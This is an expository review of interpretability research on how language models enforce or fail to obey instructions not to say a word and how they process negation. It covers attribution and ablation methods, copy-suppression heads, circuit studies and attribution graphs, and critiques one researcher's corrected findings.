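Attribution can also credit a component with an effect that later layers cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. Six attention heads in the third layer together removed about 91 percent of what one head in the first layer had written. Attribution still credited the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". It gave the head about the same credit when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been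 using the cupboard sentence.

Layer 27's shares are more trustworthy than layer 22's because no later layer can cancel layer 27's output. But layer 27 may itself be cancelling an earlier layer's suppression of the forbidden word, which the attribution would also show as layer 27 promoting the word. A large positive share could therefore mean that the layer favours "book" or that it removes that suppression, and the feed-forward total doesn't distinguish between the two.

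### How much of the gap is built in

A more basic problem is that Rana sorted the answers by outcome before comparing the components. A violation is an answer in which the forbidden word got a high score. The score is the sum of the shares, so at least some shares must be higher in violations, whatever effect the rule had.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose the forbidden word's lead over its best rival is the sum of many independent, bell-shaped contributions, and the model breaks the rule whenever the lead is positive, which happens half the time. If one component's contribution has a standard deviation of s and the whole lead has a standard deviation of S, the average gap between violations and compliant answers for that component is

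gap = 1.6 · s² / S

With the invented values s = 3 and S = 5, the gap is 2.9 logits, slightly more than the 2.7 observed for the feed-forward part, even though this hypothetical component is unaffected by the rule. A component can therefore stand out just because its contribution varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

The same problem affects the main result on suppression. Among prompts with similar P0, the corrected version finds that the rule lowers the forbidden word's probability by 0.63 less in violations than in compliant answers. For example, in an invented pair of prompts with P0 = 0.95, P1 could be 0.15 where the model complies and 0.78 where it doesn't. Since P0 is about the same in both groups, the difference in suppression is a difference in P1, the probability from which the model draws its answer.

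The gap of 0.63 still confirms that the rule works well on some prompts and poorly on others of equal pressure, although it can't explain why. If P1 had been the same for all prompts with a given P0, only chance would have separated violations from compliant answers, and the gap would have been close to zero.

A fairer test would start with the rule instead of the outcome. It would measure how much adding the rule changes a component's share on each prompt, then check whether that change predicts violations on new prompts with the same P0. A component whose contribution varies only with the question would show little change.

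### What the patching adds

The corrected version also reports that copying the late-layer residual stream from the run without the rule into the run with it removes the rule's effect, and copying it the other way restores the effect.

This result is guaranteed in the last layer because the stream at the answer position alone determines the logits. Just before the last layer, little remaining computation could change the outcome, so the effect must be large there too. A model that handled the whole ban in layer 5 would give the same result.

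The layer at which the effect first appears would help to show whether layers 22 to 27 determine the outcome or only translate an earlier one into words. If replacing the stream at the answer position after layer 15 already brings the probability close to P0, most of the rule's influence has arrived by then, and later attention heads don't copy enough of it again to make up for the loss. If the replacement has no effect until layer 22, the influence arrives later, or the heads keep copying it from the rule's own tokens.

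Patching the whole stream also can't confirm what the attribution suggests about feed-forward layers, because the stream after layer 24 contains the output of every earlier component, including the heads that carried the ban. Testing the feed-forward part of layer 27 would require replacing only that part's output.

### The correction

Rana's January version told a more dramatic story, in which naming the forbidden word was itself the main cause of failure.

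| Result | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate in the lowest and highest bands of P0 | 9% and 46% | 5% and 44% |
| Feed-forward part of layer 27, violations and compliant answers | +0.386 and +0.097 | +12.4 and +9.7 |
| Attention part of layer 27, violations and compliant answers | −0.132 and −0.048 | −0.8 and −1.2 |
| Effect of copying in late layers from the run without the rule | Raises the word's probability by at most 0.07 | Removes the rule's effect |
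| Main explanation of violations | Priming by the word in the rule (87.5%) | Suppression that stays weak in the final layers |

The most instructive mistake concerns priming, the idea that mentioning a word makes the model more likely to say it. Rana calculated a priming index by subtracting the model's attention to the negation in the rule from its attention to the forbidden word. For "By the ____", the index was 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19, and the model did answer "book". Rana counted a violation as a priming failure if the index was positive or P1 was above P0, which covered 441 of the 504 violations.

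Nobody had checked the compliant answers for the attention pattern. When Rana did so for the corrected version, the pattern appeared in 90 percent of violations and 93 percent of compliant answers. If the model breaks the rule on a quarter of all prompts, seeing the pattern lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 25 percent to 24. The pattern is a poor sign of a violation because a head that carries the ban to the answer position would also be expected to attend to the banned word.

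The way the January version sorted violations made priming look even more common. It classed the remaining 63 violations as "override" failures, in which the rule lowered the word's probability but late feed-forward layers raised it again. A violation could easily meet both definitions by having a positive index and strong suppression. The two groups add up to 504, so each such case went into only one group, and the priming definition was so broad that it left few violations for the override group.

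Some of the other January numbers can't be right. For the question about Brazil's currency, where the forbidden word was "Real", the paper gave a suppression of 0.92 and a final probability of 0.82. Suppression is P0 − P1, so P0 would have to be 1.74. One likely cause is that the method added up the probabilities of different spellings of the word, including forms with a full stop or comma. Every answer that begins with "Real." also begins with "Real", so adding both probabilities counts those answers twice.

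The January patching results fail a similar check. They came from 769 prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8. The model broke the rule on a little under half of such prompts, which suggests an average P1 near 0.5. Copying in the last layer's stream from the run without the rule should therefore have raised the forbidden word's probability by about 0.3 or more, but the paper reported at most 0.07. In earlier layers, the same replacement lowered it by up to 0.22. Both results could come from copying activations to the wrong tokens, which is an easy mistake here because the prompt without the rule is a sentence shorter. Rana nevertheless presented the change of sign at layer 23 as proof that the layers from there on caused the violations.

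The ratio between the feed-forward figures fell from four to one to about 1.3 to one. The January values look like changes in probability and the November ones are in logits, which would explain much of the difference. In compliant answers, the word's probability is often near zero, so even a strong push would barely change it. In the January values, attention seemed to oppose the forbidden word more strongly in violations than in compliant answers, but in the November values it opposes the word less strongly in violations.

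The January version also stated that P0 explained 78 percent of the variance. Its table, where violation rates range from 9 to 46 percent across the five bands, suggests that P0 explains only about 16 percent of the variation in whether an individual answer breaks the rule. The 78 percent figure may describe averages over groups of prompts, which are much easier to predict.

### What is left of priming

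One sign of priming did distinguish violations from compliant answers. The rule raised the forbidden word's probability in 27 percent of violations and 13 percent of compliant answers. If a quarter of prompts end in violations, finding this increase (P1 above P0) raises the estimated chance of a violation from 25 to 41 percent. But 73 percent of violations lack this sign. Rana now concludes that naming a word can prime the model to say it, but that most violations are better described as suppression that never takes hold.

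Sorting by outcome inflates this difference as well. If P0 is 0.02 and the model says the word, P1 is probably above 0.02, so the prompt will probably count as priming. When P0 is close to 1, the probability has hardly any room to rise. The 27 percent may therefore reflect how many violations occur at low pressure as much as what caused them. The 13 percent among compliant answers is harder to dismiss, because in those cases the rule made the word more likely and the model still avoided it.

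It is less certain that the name is responsible, since adding any sentence may change the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives better evidence that the mention matters. In its experiment, Claude models copied an unrelated sentence with an instruction to think about a concept, an instruction to ignore it, or no instruction about it. The Jacobian lens almost never showed the concept when there was no instruction about it. It showed the concept on some trials when the model was told to ignore it, but on far fewer than when the model was told to think about it. A bare mention activated the concept almost as strongly as a request to focus on it. The experiment measured the models' internal states during a copying task, so it doesn't show that they would have said the word.

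The January version advised people to avoid naming what they forbid, for instance by asking for no cities or by banning "the word that rhymes with 'ferris'". Rana left testing such rules to later work. Running them on the same 2,500 prompts would distinguish the two explanations fairly well. If naming the word causes the violations, they should become rarer mainly where P0 is low, because the rule most often raises the word's probability there. If weak suppression causes them, a rule that doesn't name the word should do no better at high P0, and may do worse, because the model must first identify the word.

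## Components that suppress or promote the forbidden answer

In Rana's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the last feed-forward layer raises the forbidden word's score, but the results don't identify the components that implement the ban. To show that an attention head suppresses a forbidden answer such as "Paris", a researcher has to show that removing the head changes the answer, that the head attends to something relevant to the rule, and that its output lowers the score of "Paris". All three are needed because a head can meet any one of them for unrelated reasons.

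### Switching a head off

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the difference by splitting the output into two parts:

c(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output and δ(x) is the part specific to prompt x. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

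In this invented example, head A always lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2, and head B does so only when the prompt forbids the word. The last two columns show how much the logit rises when a researcher ablates each head on the prompt that forbids "Paris". Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over prompts that permit the word.

| Head | Effect with permission | Effect with ban | Rise after zero ablation | Rise after mean ablation |
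|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Only mean ablation shows that head A is unrelated to the ban. But this result depends on the reference prompts. If they all contained bans, the mean μ would include a general signal that something is forbidden, and mean ablation would leave that signal in place.

Zero ablation can also disrupt later layers, which rarely or never received zeros from that head during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones output zeros instead of their averages. Mean ablation may be too gentle, however. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, its effects often barely differed between groups of heads.

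Zhou and colleagues introduced a third method, attention-sink ablation, for their study of negation. The method lets the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, which is usually a marker with no content. Heads tend to attend to the first token when their function doesn't apply to the input. In the six models tested, these two tokens already received 64 to 80 percent of the last token's attention on average, so the restriction should leave a head close to its inactive state. Because the method blocks information from all other tokens at once, the result can't show whether the missing information came from "not", "Paris" or "France".

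Mistakes in the code can matter more than the choice of method. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The program removed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so the slice didn't correspond to any one head. Removing the slice before the mixing gave almost unrelated results. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

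Even a correct ablation needs a comparison with other heads and another task. Huang chose the five heads that mattered most for copying a repeated sequence of words, then tested them on new sequences. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads, but it also made the model worse at arithmetic. Chance could plausibly explain the extra damage to copying compared with arithmetic, especially in a bigger second run. A similar check for a ban would also ablate the supposed suppressor on the permission prompt, where the ablation should have much less effect on "Paris".

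### A head that suppresses copying

The best-understood suppressor is L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what it does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

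The researchers established this partly from the head's weights. To find out what the head writes, they calculated how attending to a given token would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

change in logits = W_U · W_OV · m(token)

Here m(token) is the output of the first feed-forward layer for that token, W_OV is the head's combined value and output matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. A similar calculation for attention used the predicted word as the query and each possible earlier word as a key. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match was the predicted word itself.

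These calculations describe idealised inputs, so McDougall's group also tested the explanation on real text. They deleted everything the head did except lowering the words it attended to, and kept only its attention to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, using a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence:

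share explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_ablated

D_reduced is the distance with the cut-down head, and D_ablated is the distance with mean ablation of the head's direct effect. The share was 76.9 percent. This does not show when or how strongly the head becomes active. The researchers also found weaker versions of the same behaviour in Pythia models.

L10H7 suppresses a word that the model is about to say if that word has already appeared, whether the prompt forbids, permits or only mentions it. This can help or hurt, depending on the task. In a sentence that names John once and Mary twice and breaks off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the head suppresses "John", the correct answer, because earlier heads have copied that name. A head that pushes against the forbidden word may therefore have nothing to do with the ban. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of models given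 false statements in the prompt, reaches a similar conclusion about heads that favour the true answer. They seem to suppress copying in general rather than detect false statements.

McDougall's group suggested that such heads might develop to correct crude copying by earlier parts of the model, and training checkpoints offer some support. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the repeated name and chose the correct one in only 32 percent of cases. Replacing the outputs of selected heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name shifted its preference toward the correct name. The head that later suppressed the repeated name was almost inactive at that stage, directing less than 1 percent of its attention to the name's second mention.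 Giving the early model the fully trained version of that head produced 35 to 68 percent of the total improvement, depending on model size. A small or briefly trained model may therefore copy a forbidden word because it has learned to copy but not yet to suppress.

### Thirty-five components that enforce a ban

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word but not to say a particular word. They then gave it an incomplete fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". One version of the prompt forbade the correct answer, "California", and another forbade an incorrect one, such as "Florida".

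The final residual stream of this model is a sum of 1,057 parts: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. The researchers took one part from the prompt that forbade "California", put it into the sum for the other prompt, and measured the change in the log-odds of "California". They changed only the sum, so the later layers couldn't react. The effect of part r on the correct answer a is:

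effect = log-odds of a (r from the California ban, all else from the Florida ban) − log-odds of a (everything from the Florida ban)

They then ranked the parts and swapped them in cumulatively. Swapping the top 35 (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers) lowered the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 1,100, as much as swapping all 1,057. The number of parts needed was similar in the larger Llama-2 models, at 36 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

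The 35 parts match the net effect of the ban, but many of the other 1,022 add to the suppression or work against it. Swapping more parts raised the effect above the total, and it then fell sharply when the last ones were swapped, because those parts favoured the correct answer.

The most important head, in layer 18, lowers the odds of the forbidden answer by a factor of 2.3 on its own, which is only 12 percent of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale. It directs 57 percent of its attention to the forbidden word and tends to lower the odds of whatever it attends to. The twelfth most important component, a head in layer 31, directs only 0.04 percent of its attention to the forbidden word. It may collect information about the ban that earlier heads have moved to other tokens. Another head directs 8.4 percent of its attention to the forbidden word but has almost no effect on the answer.

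The suppressing heads attend more strongly to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer. The ban alone can't explain this, since both prompts forbid a word. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small responds to predicted words in the same way. Such a mechanism would be useful for a ban, because forbidding "Florida" only matters if the model is about to say it. The layer 18 head's attention depended on processing in earlier layers at both the forbidden word and the last token, and hardly at all on the word's position. Other heads followed different patterns. Wang and colleagues could not fully work out what determines where even one suppressing head attends, and they describe the mechanism as closer to a set of messy heuristics than a simple algorithm.

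The data include only facts where forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by at least a factor of 100, which excludes prompts where the rule had little effect. The prompt that forbids "Florida" also leaves out the word "California", so the comparison changes both whether "California" is forbidden and whether it is mentioned. Some of the 35 parts may respond to the mention of the word instead of the ban on it.

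### A failure predicted from the mechanism

Wang's group noticed that one suppressing head, in layer 27, attended to "California" even when the prompt forbade a different word. Mentioning California should therefore make the model suppress it as an answer, even when the prompt doesn't forbid it. To test this, they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. The model gave "California" a probability of 96.3 percent. When they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7 percent, and the top answer became "San Francisco".

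This is stronger evidence than a description of the original prompts, because the researchers used what they had learned about the heads to find a new failure. They also partly reversed that failure by restoring components from the run without the extra words. The last column gives the share of the drop in log-odds that each step recovered.

| Components restored | Probability of "California" | Share of the drop restored |
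|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 0% |
| Top suppressing head | 37.3% | 21% |
| Top three suppressing heads | 59.9% | 40% |
| The same three heads and the top four feed-forward layers | 94.3% | 91% |

The feed-forward layers account for about half of the drop, more than the three heads do, although the study examined the heads much more closely. Those layers may be reacting to the heads' output, so the two contributions can't be cleanly separated.

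The same extra words also stopped the 13-billion-parameter model from answering "California". The researchers found no version that worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, but they had not studied its heads as closely. As a further control, adding "from Florida" would show whether the effect is specific to the word "California". Adding "from California" to a prompt with no ban would show whether these heads need a ban to become active. If they don't, part of what looks like obedience in Llama-2 is ordinary copy suppression.

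### Suppressing a word or constructing an alternative

Zhou and colleagues found that, on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", models process "not" yet often favour the wrong answer. They located the opposing influence with attention-sink ablation at the last token, applied from a chosen layer to the end of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, starting the ablation at layer 17 of 32 raised accuracy on the 648 negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points.

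The researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result on the same prompts, which probably exaggerates the gains a little. The 648 prompts are also only 162 questions, each worded four ways. But a gain of 17 points is too large for either to explain. It shows that later attention prevents Llama from using information it already has about the negation. About a third of the answers are still wrong without that attention, so it isn't the only cause of the errors.

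Ablating attention a few layers at a time lowered accuracy sharply around layer 14, raised it around layer 17, and hardly changed it in much later layers. The attention that carries the negation is therefore only a few layers before the attention that works against it. Zhou's group found the same general pattern in Mistral-7B.

The researchers applied the logit lens to attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 to see whether the helpful attention suppresses the negated concept, Y, or constructs an alternative. They had another language model look for tokens related to "not Y" among the ten most promoted and tokens related to Y among the most suppressed. For example, attention promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The annotating model found promoted alternatives for more than 80 percent of prompts and suppressed concepts for more than 30 percent. Both counts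 peaked at layer 14, where ablation also did the most damage.

The gap between 80 and 30 percent is weaker evidence for construction than it looks. Far more words fit "not biodegradable" than "biodegradable", and the annotating model could search 90 promoted tokens per prompt. Its instructions gave "remaining" as an example of evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same search on the prompts without "not" would show how many matches arise by chance. Sparse autoencoders provide other evidence for construction. The researchers examined 20 prompts by hand and found features that promoted suitable alternatives in 8 of them. One feature promoted "Windows" when the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source.

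### When models repeat the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then their negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models ranged from Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to the commercial systems GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer under negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doing so most often. These failures were more common when the model was more confident in the original answer, much as violations of a word ban increase with P0.

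The researchers traced the successful cases mainly in Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which has 48 layers. Information from "not" mostly went first to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and then from there to the last token around layers 22 to 25. The resulting change at the last token was similar across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change (1 would mean an identical direction). Subtracting that mean change brought back the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases. The signal therefore seems to mean roughly "give a different answer" without specifying which one.

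Later components then determined the answer. Some heads attended less to the word that identifies the fact, such as "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attended more to "the capital of" and promoted cities in general. Neurons in the feed-forward layers promoted particular cities, often the same ones regardless of the original answer. Promoting "Paris" helps the model avoid "Madrid", but makes it more likely to break the rule when the question is about France.

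*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, describes a similar sequence. Negation first combines with information about the relation, reaches the last token in the middle-to-late layers, and then reduces attention to the subject of the fact. The study found no separate mechanism at the end that simply reverses the answer.

In Yoon's failed cases, the same mechanism was active but weaker. One head's attention to the identifying word fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model changed its answer, and from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it didn't. Attention started at about the same level in both groups, so they differ mostly in how far it fell. As with Rana's results, though, sorting prompts by outcome guarantees that some components will differ between the groups.

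The researchers therefore intervened in cases where the model had failed. Removing what the selected heads collected from the identifying word changed the answer in only 5 percent of these cases. Doubling the change that negation produced in the selected neurons changed the answer in 41 percent, and combining the two interventions added just one percentage point. Promoting an alternative more strongly thus repaired many more failures than weakening retrieval of the original answer. The comparison isn't quite even, because doubling the change can push an activation beyond its normal range, while removing a contribution only reduces it to zero.

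Yoon and colleagues also trained the model to make larger corrections when it was more confident in the original answer. On questions from the source used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 58 to 97 percent, and most of the improvement carried over to other sources. This doesn't confirm the diagnosis, since three standard training methods not based on it changed even more answers. But two of them often led the model to give the wrong type of answer, and the third led it to keep repeating a few stock alternatives. With the new method, the model almost always gave the right type of answer, and its answers stayed nearly as varied as before.

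### A negation circuit in GPT-2 that is hard to interpret

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, attribute negation in GPT-2 Small to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. They compared the probability of the same target word t after an affirmative and a negated beginning:

score = ln P(t | affirmative) − ln P(t | negated)

They count a positive score as a failure. But if t is "Paris", a model that handles negation correctly should assign it a lower probability after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which gives a positive score. All of the sentences about capitals had positive scores, so the table's 100 percent failure rate may show that the model responds to "not".

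The interventions raise a similar problem. Copying every activation from the affirmative run into the negated one would make the two probabilities equal and the score zero. Sentences about abilities had an average score of 0.96, so copying in heads that carry affirmative information should have lowered it. Instead, it raised the score more than zero ablation of the same heads did. On a separate set of 360 natural sentence pairs, ablation lowered the average score by only 0.007. The heads evidently affect the probabilities, but it is unclear whether they help the model process negation.

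The code may be another source of error. Al Mofael and colleagues describe recording the attention vector after its output projection and then replacing each head's slice. If they took the slices from that vector, they made the mistake that Huang found. This model may not have much of a mechanism to find anyway. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-2 Small scored near chance on artificial tests of logic and relied on which words were present.

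### Does forbidding a word make it more likely?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling a model not to mention something can backfire, much as telling a person not to think of something can. Their 5,000 prompts introduce a topic, add an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. In most models, the word was most likely soon after the instruction and became less likely as the text went on.

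Mann and colleagues then disabled each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Some heads changed the forbidden word's logit by as much as 4, but most had little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 percent of the increase. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were around layers 12 to 17. The researchers conclude that early layers suppress the word and that a few heads in the middle layers partly undo this.

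Their comparisons can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it, because the neutral prompt leaves out both the ban and the word. In the comparison of five versions of the Paris prompt, the invented Model A was more likely to say "Paris" with the ban than with no rule, but much less likely than with permission to say it. Under Mann's comparison, this would count as a rebound even though the ban works in the intended direction.

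The study's main measure of rebound has a similar weakness. It compares the forbidden word's probability at each point with its average probability after the longest intervening texts. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, so a word from the previous sentence will usually be more likely than one from a thousand tokens earlier, with or without a ban. The results show that the forbidden word becomes more likely after the instruction, but not that "do not" causes the increase.

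The amplifying heads may therefore be ordinary copying heads. Ablating them on "You may mention sheep" would test this, because a copying head should promote "sheep" whether the prompt permits or forbids the word. The study also describes L10H7 in GPT-2 Small as suppressing forbidden tokens, although McDougall's group showed only that it suppresses copied ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a forbidden concept stays readable in the activations of models that obey the ban, so its presence there doesn't imply that any component is amplifying it.

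### Why the accounts differ

The studies of models with 7 to 12 billion parameters appear to disagree about where the important computation happens.

| Model | Task | Layers | Components identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Correct answer forbidden | Leading heads in 18 to 31 of 32 | 28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers suppress the answer |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | "Do not mention" a word | 8 to 17 of 32 | Some heads suppress the word, others amplify it |
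| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Negated description | Around 14 and 17 of 32 | Attention carries the negation, later attention opposes it, feed-forward layers promote alternatives |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | Negated question | Signal arrives at 22 to 25 of 48, heads and neurons act later | Heads weaken retrieval, neurons promote alternatives |

Measuring depth as a share of the whole model removes some of the disagreement. The negation passes to the last token at about 44 percent of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B and about 50 percent in Gemma 3. The depth of the harmful attention varies more. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the best layer to start removing it was just over halfway through Llama and Mistral, but about four fifths of the way through the two Qwen models. The prompts and method were the same, so the difference comes from the models. Rana's focus on the last six layers of a Qwen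 model therefore doesn't contradict results from the middle of a Llama model.

Other differences between the results come from the methods. Wang's group measured only what each component added directly to the final sum. This favours late components, because it leaves out the contribution of a middle-layer head that passes the ban to a later head. Mann's group let the effects of an ablation spread through the rest of the model, so early heads could have large effects. They also ablated only heads, so their results can't show whether feed-forward layers matter. Wherever researchers tested both heads and feed-forward layers, both contributed.

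Wang's ranking uses the log-odds of "California", which, like the logit difference, can't distinguish suppression from construction. The weights of the top ten heads do point to suppression, because on average each head lowers the logit of the token it attends to more than the logits of other tokens.

The explanations of failure are also more alike than they seem. Zhou and colleagues attribute wrong answers to late attention that overrides the negation, and Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak, but both describe a sum in which support for the original answer outweighs the opposition to it. One could distinguish the explanations by comparing successes and failures with equal confidence in the original answer. In the failures, the late attention should contribute more if the first explanation is right, and the correction should contribute less if the second is.

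### Understanding "not" and obeying "do not"

Most of this evidence concerns negated facts, which differ from prohibitions. "Madrid" is a false answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model that understands the question has no reason to give it. If a model is told "Do not say Paris" and then asked for the capital of France, "Paris" is still the correct answer, and the model has to withhold it even though the rest of the prompt supports it.

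Models may handle these tasks differently, judging by their replacement answers. Under a ban, Llama-2-7b-chat usually gives the next answer in its original ranking, skipping close variants of the forbidden word. For example, if the ranking is "Football", "Futbol", "Tennis", a ban on "Football" reliably produces "Tennis". Suppression alone would have this effect. Under negation, Gemma 3 tends to give a favourite member of the category, which suggests that it actively promotes one.

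The model also has to route information differently for a ban on one word than for a negated question. In a negated question, "not" applies to the relation "the capital of", so the model only has to weaken the link from "Spain" to "Madrid". A ban must be more selective, because if the model attended less to "France" in response to every ban, forbidding "Rome" would also make it less likely to say "Paris". The model therefore has to compare the forbidden word with the answer it is about to give, as the suppressing heads in Llama-2 seem to do.

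These comparisons still involve different models, so the contrast may not come from the tasks. Running both tasks on the same instruction-tuned model, with the same facts and ablation method, could settle this. The prompts might be "Do not say Paris. The capital of France is" and "A city that is not the capital of France is", each with a matched version that has no negation. If ablating one set of heads brings back "Paris" in both, the model uses some of the same heads to understand negation and to obey a ban. If ablating the heads that matter for the ban has no effect on the negated description, accuracy on negated facts is weak evidence of whether the model can follow a prohibition.

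## Drawing the path with attribution graphs

Ranking heads and layers shows which parts of a model make a forbidden word more or less likely, but it shows much less about what each part responds to or how one part affects the next. An attribution graph shows some of this for a single prompt by breaking the computation into smaller pieces that are easier to interpret.

### Why heads and layers are too coarse

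Rana's figures for the last feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are totals over thousands of neurons, which may have different functions. Attention heads have the same problem, since a head such as L10H7 in GPT-2 Small can be active for reasons unrelated to the ban in the prompt.

Single neurons are much smaller units, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build their graphs from learned features instead.

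### Features and transcoders

A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output y from its input x in two steps:

a = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec · a + b_dec

The function f sets negative or small values to zero. Each number in a is the activation of one feature, and a often has at least 32 times as many numbers as x. Training minimises the gap between ŷ and y and limits how many features are active at once. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen's group trained for an 18-layer research model, an average of 88 features out of 10 million were active at each token. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most and checks which output tokens it promotes.

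Ordinary feature dictionaries leave the nonlinear feed-forward layers in place between one set of features and the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders instead. A transcoder feature replaces part of the feed-forward computation and always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation, so its direct effect on a later feature is easy to calculate.

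A per-layer transcoder uses only the features of one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

This makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version had a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

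### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing every feed-forward layer with its transcoder gives a substitute for the whole model, but small errors add up from layer to layer. The method corrects for this on one chosen prompt by adding an error term, y − ŷ, at each layer and token to make up for what the transcoder missed. It also copies the attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the original run and holds them fixed.

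The only nonlinear step left is the function f inside each feature. The input to a feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge of the graph:

edge from s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source. The effective weight w(s→t) is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation, summed over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. If a head gives "Paris" 40 percent of its attention, the route through that head includes a factor of 0.4. One backward pass computes all the edges into one target. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, these direct effects are exact, but they leave out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

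Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to find the nodes that matter. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a looser one left 236.

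The researcher then groups features that do the same job on this prompt, because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen's group wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A box labelled "say Paris" would therefore usually stand for several features. Grouping takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate quoted in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

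The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researcher changes a group of features in the original and checks whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### A small graph for the Paris prompt

The graph below has five nodes and one error term, and all its numbers are invented. The output is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon".

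| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 4.0 | 0.5 | "Say Paris" | +2.0 |
| Banned "Paris" | 2.0 | 0.5 | "Say Paris" | +1.0 |
| Banned "Paris" | 2.0 | 1.0 | "Avoid this word" | +2.0 |
| "Say Paris" | 3.0 | 0.9 | Output | +2.7 |
| "Avoid this word" | 2.0 | −1.5 | Output | −3.0 |
| Error at "is" | | | Output | +0.5 |

The edges into the output add up to +0.2, so the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 55 percent. One path runs from "France" through "say Paris" and promotes the word. Another runs from the banned "Paris" in the rule through "avoid this word" and suppresses it, subtracting 3.0 from the output. The banned word also feeds "say Paris", which adds 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. This copying effect makes naming a forbidden word risky, but the rule's net effect here is still −2.1.

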